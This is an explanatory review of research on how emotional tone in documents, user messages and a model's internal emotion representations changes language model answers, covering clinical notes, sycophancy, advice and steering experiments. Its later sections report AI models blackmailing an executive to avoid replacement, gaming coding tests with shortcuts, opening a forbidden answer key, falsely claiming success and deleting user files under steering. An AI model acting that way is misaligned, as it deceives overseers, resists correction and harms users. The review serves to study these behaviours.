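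Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, answered 48% of questions correctly on neutral passages and 31% on angry ones. It scored lower on passages with any emotional tone, including happy ones, than on neutral passages. Training on similar questions raised the neutral and angry scores to 58% and 42%, which narrowed the gap only from 17 points to 16.

Each tone has the same number of questions, so sample size can't be the cause, but each tone has its own passages and questions. The table shows how much the tones differ in other ways. Its last column shows how often people gave exactly the expected answer to a sample of the questions.

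| Tone | Average passage length (words) | Llama 3.1 8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 177 | 48% | 47.3% |
| Excitement | 59 | 39% | 46.5% |
| Sarcasm | 51 | 39% | 39.7% |
| Disgust | 44 | 38% | 40.8% |
| Happiness | 77 | 36% | 42.0% |
| Surprise | 48 | 36% | 38.6% |
| Fear | 57 | 34% | 48.5% |
| Sadness | 70 | 34% | 44.8% |
| Anger | 49 | 31% | 36.8% |

People scored 10.5 points lower on the angry passages than on the neutral ones, and the model scored 17 points lower, so the questions about angry passages were probably harder. Harder questions can't explain all of the model's lower scores, because people did slightly better on fearful passages than on neutral ones, while the model did 14 points worse. But the neutral passages were more than three times as long as most of the others, and may have stated the answers more fully.

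Reichman and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the model's attention. For each token, they measured how far away the text it drew on was, and how widely its attention weights were spread. One measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when all the weight falls on one token, and log n when n tokens share it equally. Attention reached further and was more spread out in excited and angry passages than in sad and disgusted ones.

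One classifier used a set of such measurements to identify the tone of a passage with 86% accuracy. Another used them to predict whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best predictor was the attention of the answer's tokens. The model was more likely to be right when these tokens attended mostly to a few others.

This shows that attention differs between the groups of passages and that some of the differences correlate with accuracy, but not that emotion causes either. Length and vocabulary also affect attention, and the maximum entropy, log n, rises with length. A classifier could therefore recognise many neutral passages just because they are long.

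A better test would be to ask models the same question about one passage rewritten in several tones. Reichman and colleagues had a model produce such rewrites, but used them for training. They penalised models for processing two versions of a passage differently, except in the part of the internal state that varies with emotion. When the training questions came from a neutral dataset, this raised accuracy by about 3 points on average compared with ordinary training. But when three models were trained and tested on the researchers' own emotional passages, the method did about 5 to 8 points worse than ordinary training.

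If tone were the main obstacle, the method should have helped most on those passages, though flaws in the machine-written rewrites might also have lowered the scores. Tone may well have some effect on this model, but the 17-point gap does not measure it.

### One sentence in a patient's notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the tone. Clinical experts on the Johns Hopkins University team wrote a neutral case note for each of four conditions that often attract prejudice: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with language that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, but kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same.

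| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Doubt | Discomfort limits a test of movement | The patient makes a "poor effort" in the test |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Disparagement | The patient suspects fibromyalgia after "his own research" | The patient has decided on fibromyalgia after "a Google search" |

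Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the notes and chose one of four treatments. For cirrhosis, the most limited option was only a reminder to follow medical advice, and the most comprehensive was hospital admission and referral for a possible transplant. The most limited option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50, and the most comprehensive 100. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 1,920 questions per model and condition.

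All nine models shifted towards recommending less treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew with the number of sentences. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment most. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their recommendations most, and GLM-5 changed least. The wording affected the recommendations far more than the patient's demographic details did. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors reacted similarly to such language.

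The models also rated their attitude towards the patient, such as how much they respected the patient. These ratings fell for every model and condition, sometimes when the recommended treatment barely changed. Huang and colleagues infer that the stigmatizing language damages the model's internal representation of the patient. But the ratings, like the anxiety scores, only measure how a model answers a questionnaire.

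The change in treatment is stronger evidence, though Huang and colleagues go slightly too far in attributing all of it to framing, because some of the pairs differ in content. "Poor effort" and discomfort are different explanations of the same test result, and "frequently" means more often than "sometimes". The doubts of a clinician who met the patient are also some evidence, although a prejudiced clinician's doubts are worth little. The pair about pain is much closer to a pure change of tone, since the patient reports the same level of pain in both versions. The single sentences were chosen at random from the 21, so the average effect mixes both kinds of pair.

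The scores also measure how much treatment a model recommends, and more treatment isn't always better. One of the scales gives the highest score to the largest dose of a strong opioid. The study therefore shows that the wording shifted recommendations in the same direction in every model, but not what share of the recommendations were wrong.

In these tests, the researchers had turned off or minimized the models' reasoning. Letting the most affected model for each condition reason more reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and it helped less when the notes contained a lot of stigmatizing language. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognizing such language even though it influences them. Rewriting may also have worked less well because the researchers told the model to keep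 all objective clinical information, and a claim like "poor effort" can easily pass for an observation.

### A card game with no clear effect

Ho and colleagues found a much smaller effect of emotion on the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychology game in which the player chooses 100 times among four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 each time but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay only $50 but make a profit overall. Players have to learn this by playing. Their score is the number of choices from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

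Before the game, the model wrote a scene of about 100 words meant to provoke a particular emotion, such as anger, without naming it. The researchers then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. They tested four small open models in three types of agent, with 18 runs per setting.

Emotion had no significant effect on average, whereas in an earlier study of people, happy players improved faster at the start of the game than sad ones. Anger did make a difference for some combinations of model and agent type. In one type of agent, gpt-oss-20b was less likely to change its strategy after a bad first 20 rounds. In another, two Qwen models tried fewer decks early on, but gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B tried more. With this many comparisons, a few differences could easily be due to chance.

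The lack of a significant average effect is weak evidence that there is no effect, because 18 runs of a game this variable may not be enough to detect a fairly large one. In one type of agent, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.0 over the first 40 rounds without the angry scene and 0.2 with it, and even this difference was not significant. Profits were lower with anger in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and agent. If each combination were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The combinations aren't fully independent, so this isn't a proper test, but a modest harmful effect is still possible.

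### What might reconcile the results

One plausible explanation is that emotional text matters more when the model has little other relevant information. In the questionnaire, only the story gave GPT-4 any reason to choose one answer over another, and the model's score more than doubled. Of the case notes on four conditions, those on fibromyalgia showed the greatest effect from stigmatizing language, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because fibromyalgia has no objective test. In the card game, the agent saw its gains and losses after every choice, which soon gave it far more information than the scene it had read at the start. In Cherep and colleagues' simulated store, one line of marketing likewise affected agents most when ratings and prices were equal.

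It probably also matters whether the emotional language is relevant to the model's decision. Doubts about a patient's pain, even unfair ones, are relevant to whether it needs treatment, whereas an imagined injustice has nothing to do with a deck of cards. The grocery results don't fit this explanation well, because the traumatic stories were just as irrelevant to the shopping.

A model may also treat emotional text as a request to play a role. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a player who wants to win as much as possible should take it. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B followed this calculation almost perfectly. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and when prompted to feel anger, it sometimes gambled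 even when the odds were against it.

In Tak and colleagues' example, the model works out that the gamble is better but declines because it infers that the user wants it to show fear. It is therefore following an instruction. Ho and colleagues found only weak effects in a version of the same small model, but their angry scene included no instruction on how to play. The tasks and model versions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If instruction-following explains the effect, a traumatic story should have less effect on the questionnaire or the shopping when the model reads it as a news report about someone else.

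This could also explain why reasoning helps in one study and does harm in another. Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing language influenced models less when they reasoned more, while Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more sensitive to the emotion in the prompt. Reasoning may help a model do whatever it understands its task to be, such as paying more attention to the test results when treating a patient or refusing every gamble when acting afraid.

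## Distress and anger in the user's own words

Users also tell chatbots that they are scared, lonely or furious while asking for help. A model has better reason to respond to its user's feelings than to those of a stranger whose web page it reads, but the user's feelings can still influence the answer too much.

### One emotional sentence before a test question

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One example was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The tests covered school arithmetic, difficult general reasoning, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. Three open models answered the questions: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

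Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. In arithmetic, no emotional opening changed any of the three models' scores by more than half a point. Rewriting the whole question in a surprised tone lowered their scores by 6.6 to 7.8 points, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the rewording rather than the emotion. Scores on social situations varied more, and the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

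Stronger wording added little. On the medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had about the same effect as "I am afraid". Sentences written by four graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o, but that comparison covered only one model and 219 questions.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose the emotion for each question, which improved accuracy more reliably than using one emotion throughout. They conclude that emotion carries a weak but usable signal. However, they did not try choosing among six neutral sentences, which might have worked just as well.

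### What a fixed answer can hide

A multiple-choice exam question has the same right answer however the person asking it feels, and the options limit what a model can say. Advice can vary much more. A model can get every medical exam question right and still leave out a warning when it talks to someone who is upset, and an accuracy score would not show the omission. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers may be affected differently.

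*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with simulated users who announced rash plans and asked for approval. One user was an office worker about to quit and write full-time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing, and six months of savings. The user presented the facts over several turns, either neutrally or while expressing burnout, loneliness and desperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. Scoring the replies again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same pattern.

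| Model | Neutral | Distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

On average, distress raised the score from 18.6 to 31.5. Only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. The same facts in a single message gave an average score of 12.2, which was not significantly different from the score for the neutral conversation. Conversation length therefore probably explains little of the increase.

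The score mixes substance with tone, though. It adds up eight items, each worth up to four points, including praise and supportive tone. If a reply scored one point higher on both but gave the same warnings, its total would rise by 6.25, about half the average effect. Burnout is also a reason to consider leaving a job, even though $75 a month isn't enough to live on. The study is good evidence that distress changes the advice people receive, but it probably overstates how much the substance changes.

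Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, also found that emotion affected feedback more than accuracy. Adding emotional sentences changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 2% at most. The model also gave feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems, presented with and without machine-written expressions of insecurity. When it compared the two sets of feedback, it rated the feedback to the insecure user as more positive only 22 to 27% of the time. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o mini, an old model, wrote most of the emotional sentences, gave the feedback and judged it. The effect is also in the opposite direction to the one Shin and colleagues found, so distress may not always make a model more encouraging.

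### Advice on 67 brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. One in the brain may never burst, but if it does, the bleeding can be fatal. Repair also carries risks, whether surgeons close the aneurysm with a clip in an open operation or fill it with coils passed through the blood vessels, so doctors often recommend observation.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67 real aneurysm cases from a hospital service in Melbourne. The service's specialists had recommended observation for 49 patients and repair for 18. Each model read every case in four versions: a clinician's third-person account, the same facts in the patient's voice, the patient's account with a statement of fear about treatment, and the patient's account with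 a statement of fear about leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered five times per version, and the researchers used the most common recommendation.

The first number in each cell below is how many times the model recommended repair, and the second is how many times it made no firm recommendation. In all other cases it recommended observation.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
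|---|---|---|---|
| Third person | 29 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 32 / 0 |
| Patient, neutral | 29 / 0 | 24 / 4 | 21 / 4 |
| Patient, afraid of treatment | 29 / 1 | 15 / 13 | 24 / 1 |
| Patient, afraid of no treatment | 32 / 0 | 19 / 7 | 20 / 6 |

Gemini's recommendations changed most when the account was told in the patient's voice, before anyone had expressed fear. It switched from repair to observation in seven cases and never the other way. In the cases where they still recommended repair, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also shifted from clips towards coils.

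Among cases that got a firm recommendation in both versions being compared, 78 to 97% got the same one, including the same choice between clips and coils. When the researchers added fear to the neutral patient's account, 18 recommendations moved away from the specialists' decision and 10 moved towards it. Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety mostly moves models away from expert opinion.

This conclusion is too strong. The models already agreed with the specialists on whether to treat in about three quarters of the neutral cases, so even random changes would probably break agreement more often than they created it. The count of moves away also includes changes from one wrong option to another. And the researchers did not rerun the neutral account to measure how often the recommendation would change by chance.

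The models also didn't consistently recommend what the patient seemed to want. GPT-5.4 recommended repair slightly more often to patients who feared going untreated, but Gemini recommended it more often to those who feared treatment. Emotion had the clearest effect on Claude. When patients feared treatment, it switched from recommending repair to making no firm recommendation in ten cases, and never switched the other way. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's training method, but they did not test that explanation.

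Tone changed much more than the recommendations. When patients feared going untreated instead of fearing treatment, the share of Gemini's replies that opened with empathy rose from 40% to 85%, while Claude's fell from 48% to 28%. GPT-5.4's replies never opened with empathy for either fear. Length changed little, with Claude's replies averaging about 240 words in both cases, GPT-5.4's just under 100, and Gemini's 113 and 125. The researchers compared tone and length only between the two kinds of fear, not with replies to calm patients.

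They were most concerned about Gemini, which combined this empathy with confident language when patients feared going untreated. A frightened person might find such a reply especially convincing. But Gemini recommended repair to these patients about as often as to neutral ones, so the warmer tone didn't come with a general shift towards what the patient seemed to want.

### Criticism that goes missing

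A model can also get its facts right but leave out its opinion. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. Seven models first evaluated each post as someone else's, then received it as a message from the user. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

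In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When asked to evaluate the juror, a model called these actions highly unethical. When the user was the juror, the model wrote more gently that jurors should be impartial. When the context also included the fact that the user had been feeling sad, the model wrote that a sense of satisfaction was understandable.

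Even without any information about emotion, models often dropped their criticism when they addressed the user. Claude no longer said the author was in the wrong for 27.7% of the posts it had judged that way, and Llama for 46.3%. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this change, because the first asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post.

The effect of emotion avoids this problem because the user's post was the same whether or not an emotion was mentioned. The researchers added a line to the system prompt saying how the user had recently been feeling. Averaged over the seven models, loneliness raised the share of dropped criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. For Gemini, the increase ranged from 17.1 to 25.0 points, depending on the emotion.

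When users gave opinions, models avoided taking a position more often than they agreed. They restated the opinion, comforted the user, or moved to a safer subject. Among opinions GPT-4o had initially disagreed with, anger raised the share of replies that took no position by 63.2 percentage points, and distress raised it by 57.9. These effects are large, but they come from only about 38 opinions.

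Li and colleagues interpret a user's emotion as a "vulnerability signal" that suppresses criticism. Loneliness had a larger effect than joy, which partly supports this, but joy still had more than half the effect of loneliness, and joyful users don't seem especially vulnerable. Any personal remark about the user might produce some of the effect. The researchers could have tested this by adding an unemotional remark, such as that the user had recently moved house.

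Claude's responses changed little when the system prompt described the user's feelings, but when users themselves said they were distressed, it dropped its criticism 16.0 percentage points more often than when no emotion was mentioned.

### When the advice should change

A good doctor speaks differently to a terrified patient than to a calm one. A model may likewise open with reassurance, put the most urgent point first, or shorten its answer for someone too upset to read a long one. These changes aren't sycophantic as long as the reply still contains what the person needs to know. An operation's risks don't depend on how frightened the patient is, so the model should give the same account of them. Its recommendation should change only for a reason, such as a new fact or a stated preference.

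A preference can be a good reason to change the advice, but people don't always state theirs accurately. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, advised on the savings of real US households, whose members had stated how much financial risk they would take. Changing that answer by one level on a four-level scale moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 percentage points on average. That may be reasonable if the client has changed their mind, but not if they picked the wrong answer.

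The researchers tried three remedies. Adding the client's answers to three more questions about investing made the advice more cautious, but for most models it did not make the advice detectably steadier relative to the differences between clients. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable roughly halved the 33.5-point change, but it had the same effect when clients changed their answers deliberately. In a separate test, the warning also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Having the adviser ask one clarifying question worked much better. When clients said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, and when they confirmed it, the models followed it fully. The clients' replies were scripted and clear, so the question would probably work less well in a real conversation.

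Suppose a patient with an unruptured brain aneurysm writes, "I'm terrified it will burst, and I want the operation." The fear is relevant to the decision. *Psychological and cognitive outcomes in patients with unruptured intracranial aneurysms* notes that living with this fear can reduce quality of life even if the aneurysm never bleeds. In *The unruptured intracranial aneurysm treatment score*, Etminan, Brown and colleagues (2015) turned the views of 39 specialists into a points system for choosing between repair and observation. It recommends whichever leads by at least three points, and doctors could support either if the difference is smaller. Fear of rupture that reduces quality of life adds two points in favour of repair.

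These two points can decide a close case. If the other factors give ten points for repair and nine for observation, fear raises repair to twelve, and the system recommends repair. If they give six for repair and fourteen for observation, fear raises repair only to eight, and observation is still far ahead.

The patient's preference for surgery is a separate consideration. *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guidelines on management of unruptured intracranial aneurysms* (2022) advises doctors and patients to decide together, based on the specialists' recommendation and the patient's preference. The model should therefore explain the risks of surgery and of observation, then ask whether the patient would still choose surgery, since the fear may come from overestimating the chance of rupture. If neither option is clearly safer and the patient still prefers surgery, the model can reasonably lean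 towards repair. If observation is clearly safer, the model should say so kindly and suggest that the patient discuss their wish with the specialists.

By this standard, some of Claude's non-committal answers may have been reasonable. A patient who fears treatment may prefer to avoid it, and in a close case this could be a reason to hold back from recommending it. But an answer that only avoids the question doesn't help the patient. Narayan and colleagues grouped mixed recommendations and refusals to commit together, so we can't tell from their main results which kind Claude gave.

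### Why an attack filter would not help

The frightened patient, the lonely user and the office worker who wants to quit are telling the truth about how they feel, not trying to attack the model. Most of them don't know that expressing those feelings might change the advice they get.

Attack filters look for planted instructions or known jailbreak wording, and these messages contain neither. If developers extended the filters to emotional language, they would either block the question, leaving an upset person without an answer, or remove the emotional part. Removing it from the patient's message would delete a fear that doctors would want to consider. A filter on incoming text also can't restore a criticism that the model leaves out of its reply.

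Li and colleagues suggest training models to separate an empathetic tone from their judgement and testing them with emotional users. If this works, it should also help with a customer who feigns despair to get a refund, because the model wouldn't have to work out whether the despair is real.

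## How a model represents emotion, and what that does to its behaviour

Studies of emotional documents and emotional users compare a model's answers with and without the emotion, but they can't show what happens inside the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. They found that emotional text activates internal representations of emotions, and that artificially strengthening these representations changes what the model does. The study doesn't establish that emotional documents change a model's behaviour by activating these representations.

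### A direction for each emotion

Like the researchers who probed models for roles, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in the model's internal state. They found them as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".
2. For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.
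3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal state over each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should have become apparent.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

If m_e is the average state for emotion e, and m is the average over all emotions, the direction is

v_e = m_e − m

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. Some unrelated variation remained, so the researchers also had a model write dialogues without any emotion and recorded Claude's internal state on those. They identified the directions along which this neutral activity varied most, u₁ to u_k, taking enough of them to cover half of the variation. Then they removed these from each emotion's direction:

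v′_e = v_e − Σᵢ (uᵢ · v_e) uᵢ

An emotion's activation at a token measures how far the internal state there points along v′_e. On a large set of ordinary documents, each direction responded most strongly to passages that expressed the matching emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method would work for many other concepts, including hunger. It is therefore unsurprising that a model trained on human writing has such directions, and how it uses them is more interesting.

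### One digit in a message about a painkiller

A direction built from stories might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check this, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" direction became less active.

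In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but in its late layers the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user sounds equally cheerful in both messages, so the direction must reflect the model's assessment of the situation.

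A strongly active emotion direction isn't by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. It can reflect a fact that should affect the reply, such as the size of a drug dose. A monitor that treated every rise in "terrified" as an excessive effect of tone would wrongly flag rises caused by an overdose.

### No lasting mood

The active directions match whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. When a user writes very excitedly and Claude answers in a measured way, the "calm" direction is inactive during the user's message and active during the reply. When Claude writes a story, the active directions match the characters' emotions. The model uses nearly the same directions for whoever is speaking, whether that is Claude or someone else, and a separate set for the other speaker.

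Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's feelings were sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The researchers could not rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

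Emotion expressed early in the context can influence later text because the model can attend to earlier passages. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the representation of "happy" was more active throughout the party description after "really good" than after "really hard", and the difference was very pronounced just before the reply. An angry paragraph in a document could therefore affect a much later answer, but only if the model draws on that paragraph when it writes the answer.

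### What happens when researchers strengthen a direction

The researchers tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its internal state while it runs. They measured steering strength relative to the average size of the internal state, so at a strength of 0.05 the addition is 5% of that size.

They began with preferences. Claude chose between 64 activities in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.5 while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that an activity with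 a lead of d points wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two evenly matched activities would each win half the time. A gain of 212 points would raise one activity's win rate to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15%.

The next two experiments tested for misconduct. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the company's mail that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, Claude has to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistically possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that fails on other lists. The table shows how often Claude resorted to blackmail or used the shortcut, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

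| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version too often recognises the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the final version rarely blackmails anyone.

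On seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when its representation of "desperate" was weakened at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when it was strengthened by the same amount. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a rise from 5% to 70%, but the 5% was measured with desperation suppressed, so it isn't the model's normal rate.

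Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend on an emotion's pleasantness alone. The model's text also didn't always reveal the steering. When "desperate" was strengthened, Claude cheated on the coding task while its written reasoning remained composed.

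Strengthening the model's representations of "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased flattery. Weakening them reduced flattery but made the model harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. When "loving" was strengthened, it praised the user's gift and told them their art connects past, present and future.

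### Does an emotional document work the same way?

The "loving" representation also became more active just before Claude's reply in all 12 emotional situations that the researchers used as a check, such as a user whose dog has died. This suggests that models may leave out criticism when users are upset because the distress activates "loving", which makes the models more flattering. The study supports each step separately, but it doesn't show that a user's distress activates "loving" enough to increase flattery.

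The amount matters because steering a model is quite different from giving it a document to read. The researchers steered the model throughout the blackmail test, whereas a document activates a direction at only some tokens. An emotional document can also affect the answer in other ways, such as by suggesting what kind of reply the user wants.

Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence from unsteered behaviour. They wrote six variations of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. The variations that led to more blackmail also activated the "desperate" representation more, even before the model began to write. But six variations are very few, and they could differ in other ways that affect both the activation and the blackmail.

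The fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% when they weakened "desperate" is more informative, because it shows what happens when part of the normal activity is removed. It still isn't decisive. Subtracting a fixed amount can push the model well past neutral, and steering towards "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so quite different disturbances can reduce it.

Another study shows that steering a model along a direction can change its behaviour in ways that text activating the same direction does not. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction for pain in 25 open models. It activated when a user insulted the model or kept rejecting its work, but not when the user was suffering. Qwen 2.5 models steered along it pressed buttons that deleted things such as the user's photos in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. However, Jhaveri and colleagues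 point out that text which activated the direction naturally never led the model to choose the harmful option.

Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the emotion. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a follow-up to the pain study, steering with a random direction led to one harmful choice in 35.6% of trials and another in 26.7%. The rates for sadness were about the same, at 39.6% and 24.3%. This objection applies less to Sofroniew and colleagues' main results because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, which random disturbances wouldn't normally produce.

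A direct test would start with two versions of a document that state the same facts, one neutral and one emotional, such as the patient notes with and without stigmatizing language. The researchers would first measure how much the model's answers differ. Then they would run the emotional version again, but reset the emotion directions at each point to the values they had with the neutral version. Suppose the model recommends full treatment for 60% of patients with neutral notes and 40% with hostile ones. If the reset raises the 40% to 55%, the directions account for

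(55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 75%

of the effect. If the figure stays at 40%, the wording works by some other route.

The reset would have to cover the reply as well as the document, since the model can bring the emotion back through attention. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with random directions, because a random change can have the same effect, as it did in Mogford's test of role confusion. They should also add the activation measured on the emotional document to a run with the neutral document, to see whether the amount that occurs naturally is enough to change the answer.

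### Gemma's distress-like replies

The nearest thing to such a test used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that is unusually easy to make sound upset. In *Gemma Needs Help* (March 2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave nine models impossible number puzzles, simple questions and ordinary user requests, then repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown).

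After seven rejections on the puzzles, over 70% of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of at least 5. Some replies were abject apologies, and others were incoherent, with capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also scored high, but their replies stayed coherent. Fewer than 1% of the conversations with each of the other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reached a score of 5.

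The researchers then looked for the cause by changing the conversation:

- When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's scores stayed flat, so failing at a puzzle wasn't enough.
- When the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, only about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% normally. Much of the effect therefore came from the model reading its own increasingly frustrated text.
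- When they pasted the whole history into a single user message, 77% still reached that score by the eighth turn.

The last result matters for untrusted text because it shows that the distress doesn't depend on the roles in the conversation. A block of text describing the model's failures had the same effect as a real series of failures, although the text described the replies as the model's own.

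Soligo and colleagues compared three trained chat models with their base versions, which had learned to continue text but weren't trained further as assistants, to find out where the tendency comes from. Base models don't reliably answer in a chat, so the researchers had each model continue the opening of a frustrated Gemma reply, which Claude had reworded to disguise Gemma's style. On the puzzles, when the opening was still neutral, the continuation became highly frustrated 2% of the time for base Gemma and 6% for trained Gemma. It never did for trained Qwen or OLMo. The three base models behaved broadly alike, so the later training seems to have increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers couldn't tell which part of Gemma's training was responsible, because Google hasn't published the details.

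Training Gemma to imitate calm replies didn't help, and one version made it slightly worse. Direct preference optimisation worked much better. It trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Training on only 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, cut the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, reasoning or understanding emotions.

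The retraining is less effective once a spiral has started. When the retrained model continued an already extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Soligo and colleagues also worried that the training might hide the distress without changing whatever produced it. They found that negative emotions were weaker in the model's middle layers too, and that retraining only the last 20 layers had little effect. These results suggest that the training changed more than the wording, at least in Gemma. They still recommend preventing the problem during the original training, because a more capable model might learn to hide such states.

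### From rejection to breaking rules

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection also changes what Gemma does. They gave it up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave, such as opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. Without any steering, the rate of misbehaviour was 65% after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the difference came from opening the answer key.

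Directions for frustration and desperation, found using unrelated text, helped predict which conversations would end in misbehaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour, after adjusting for the number of rejections. The frustration visible in the model's replies did not predict misbehaviour.

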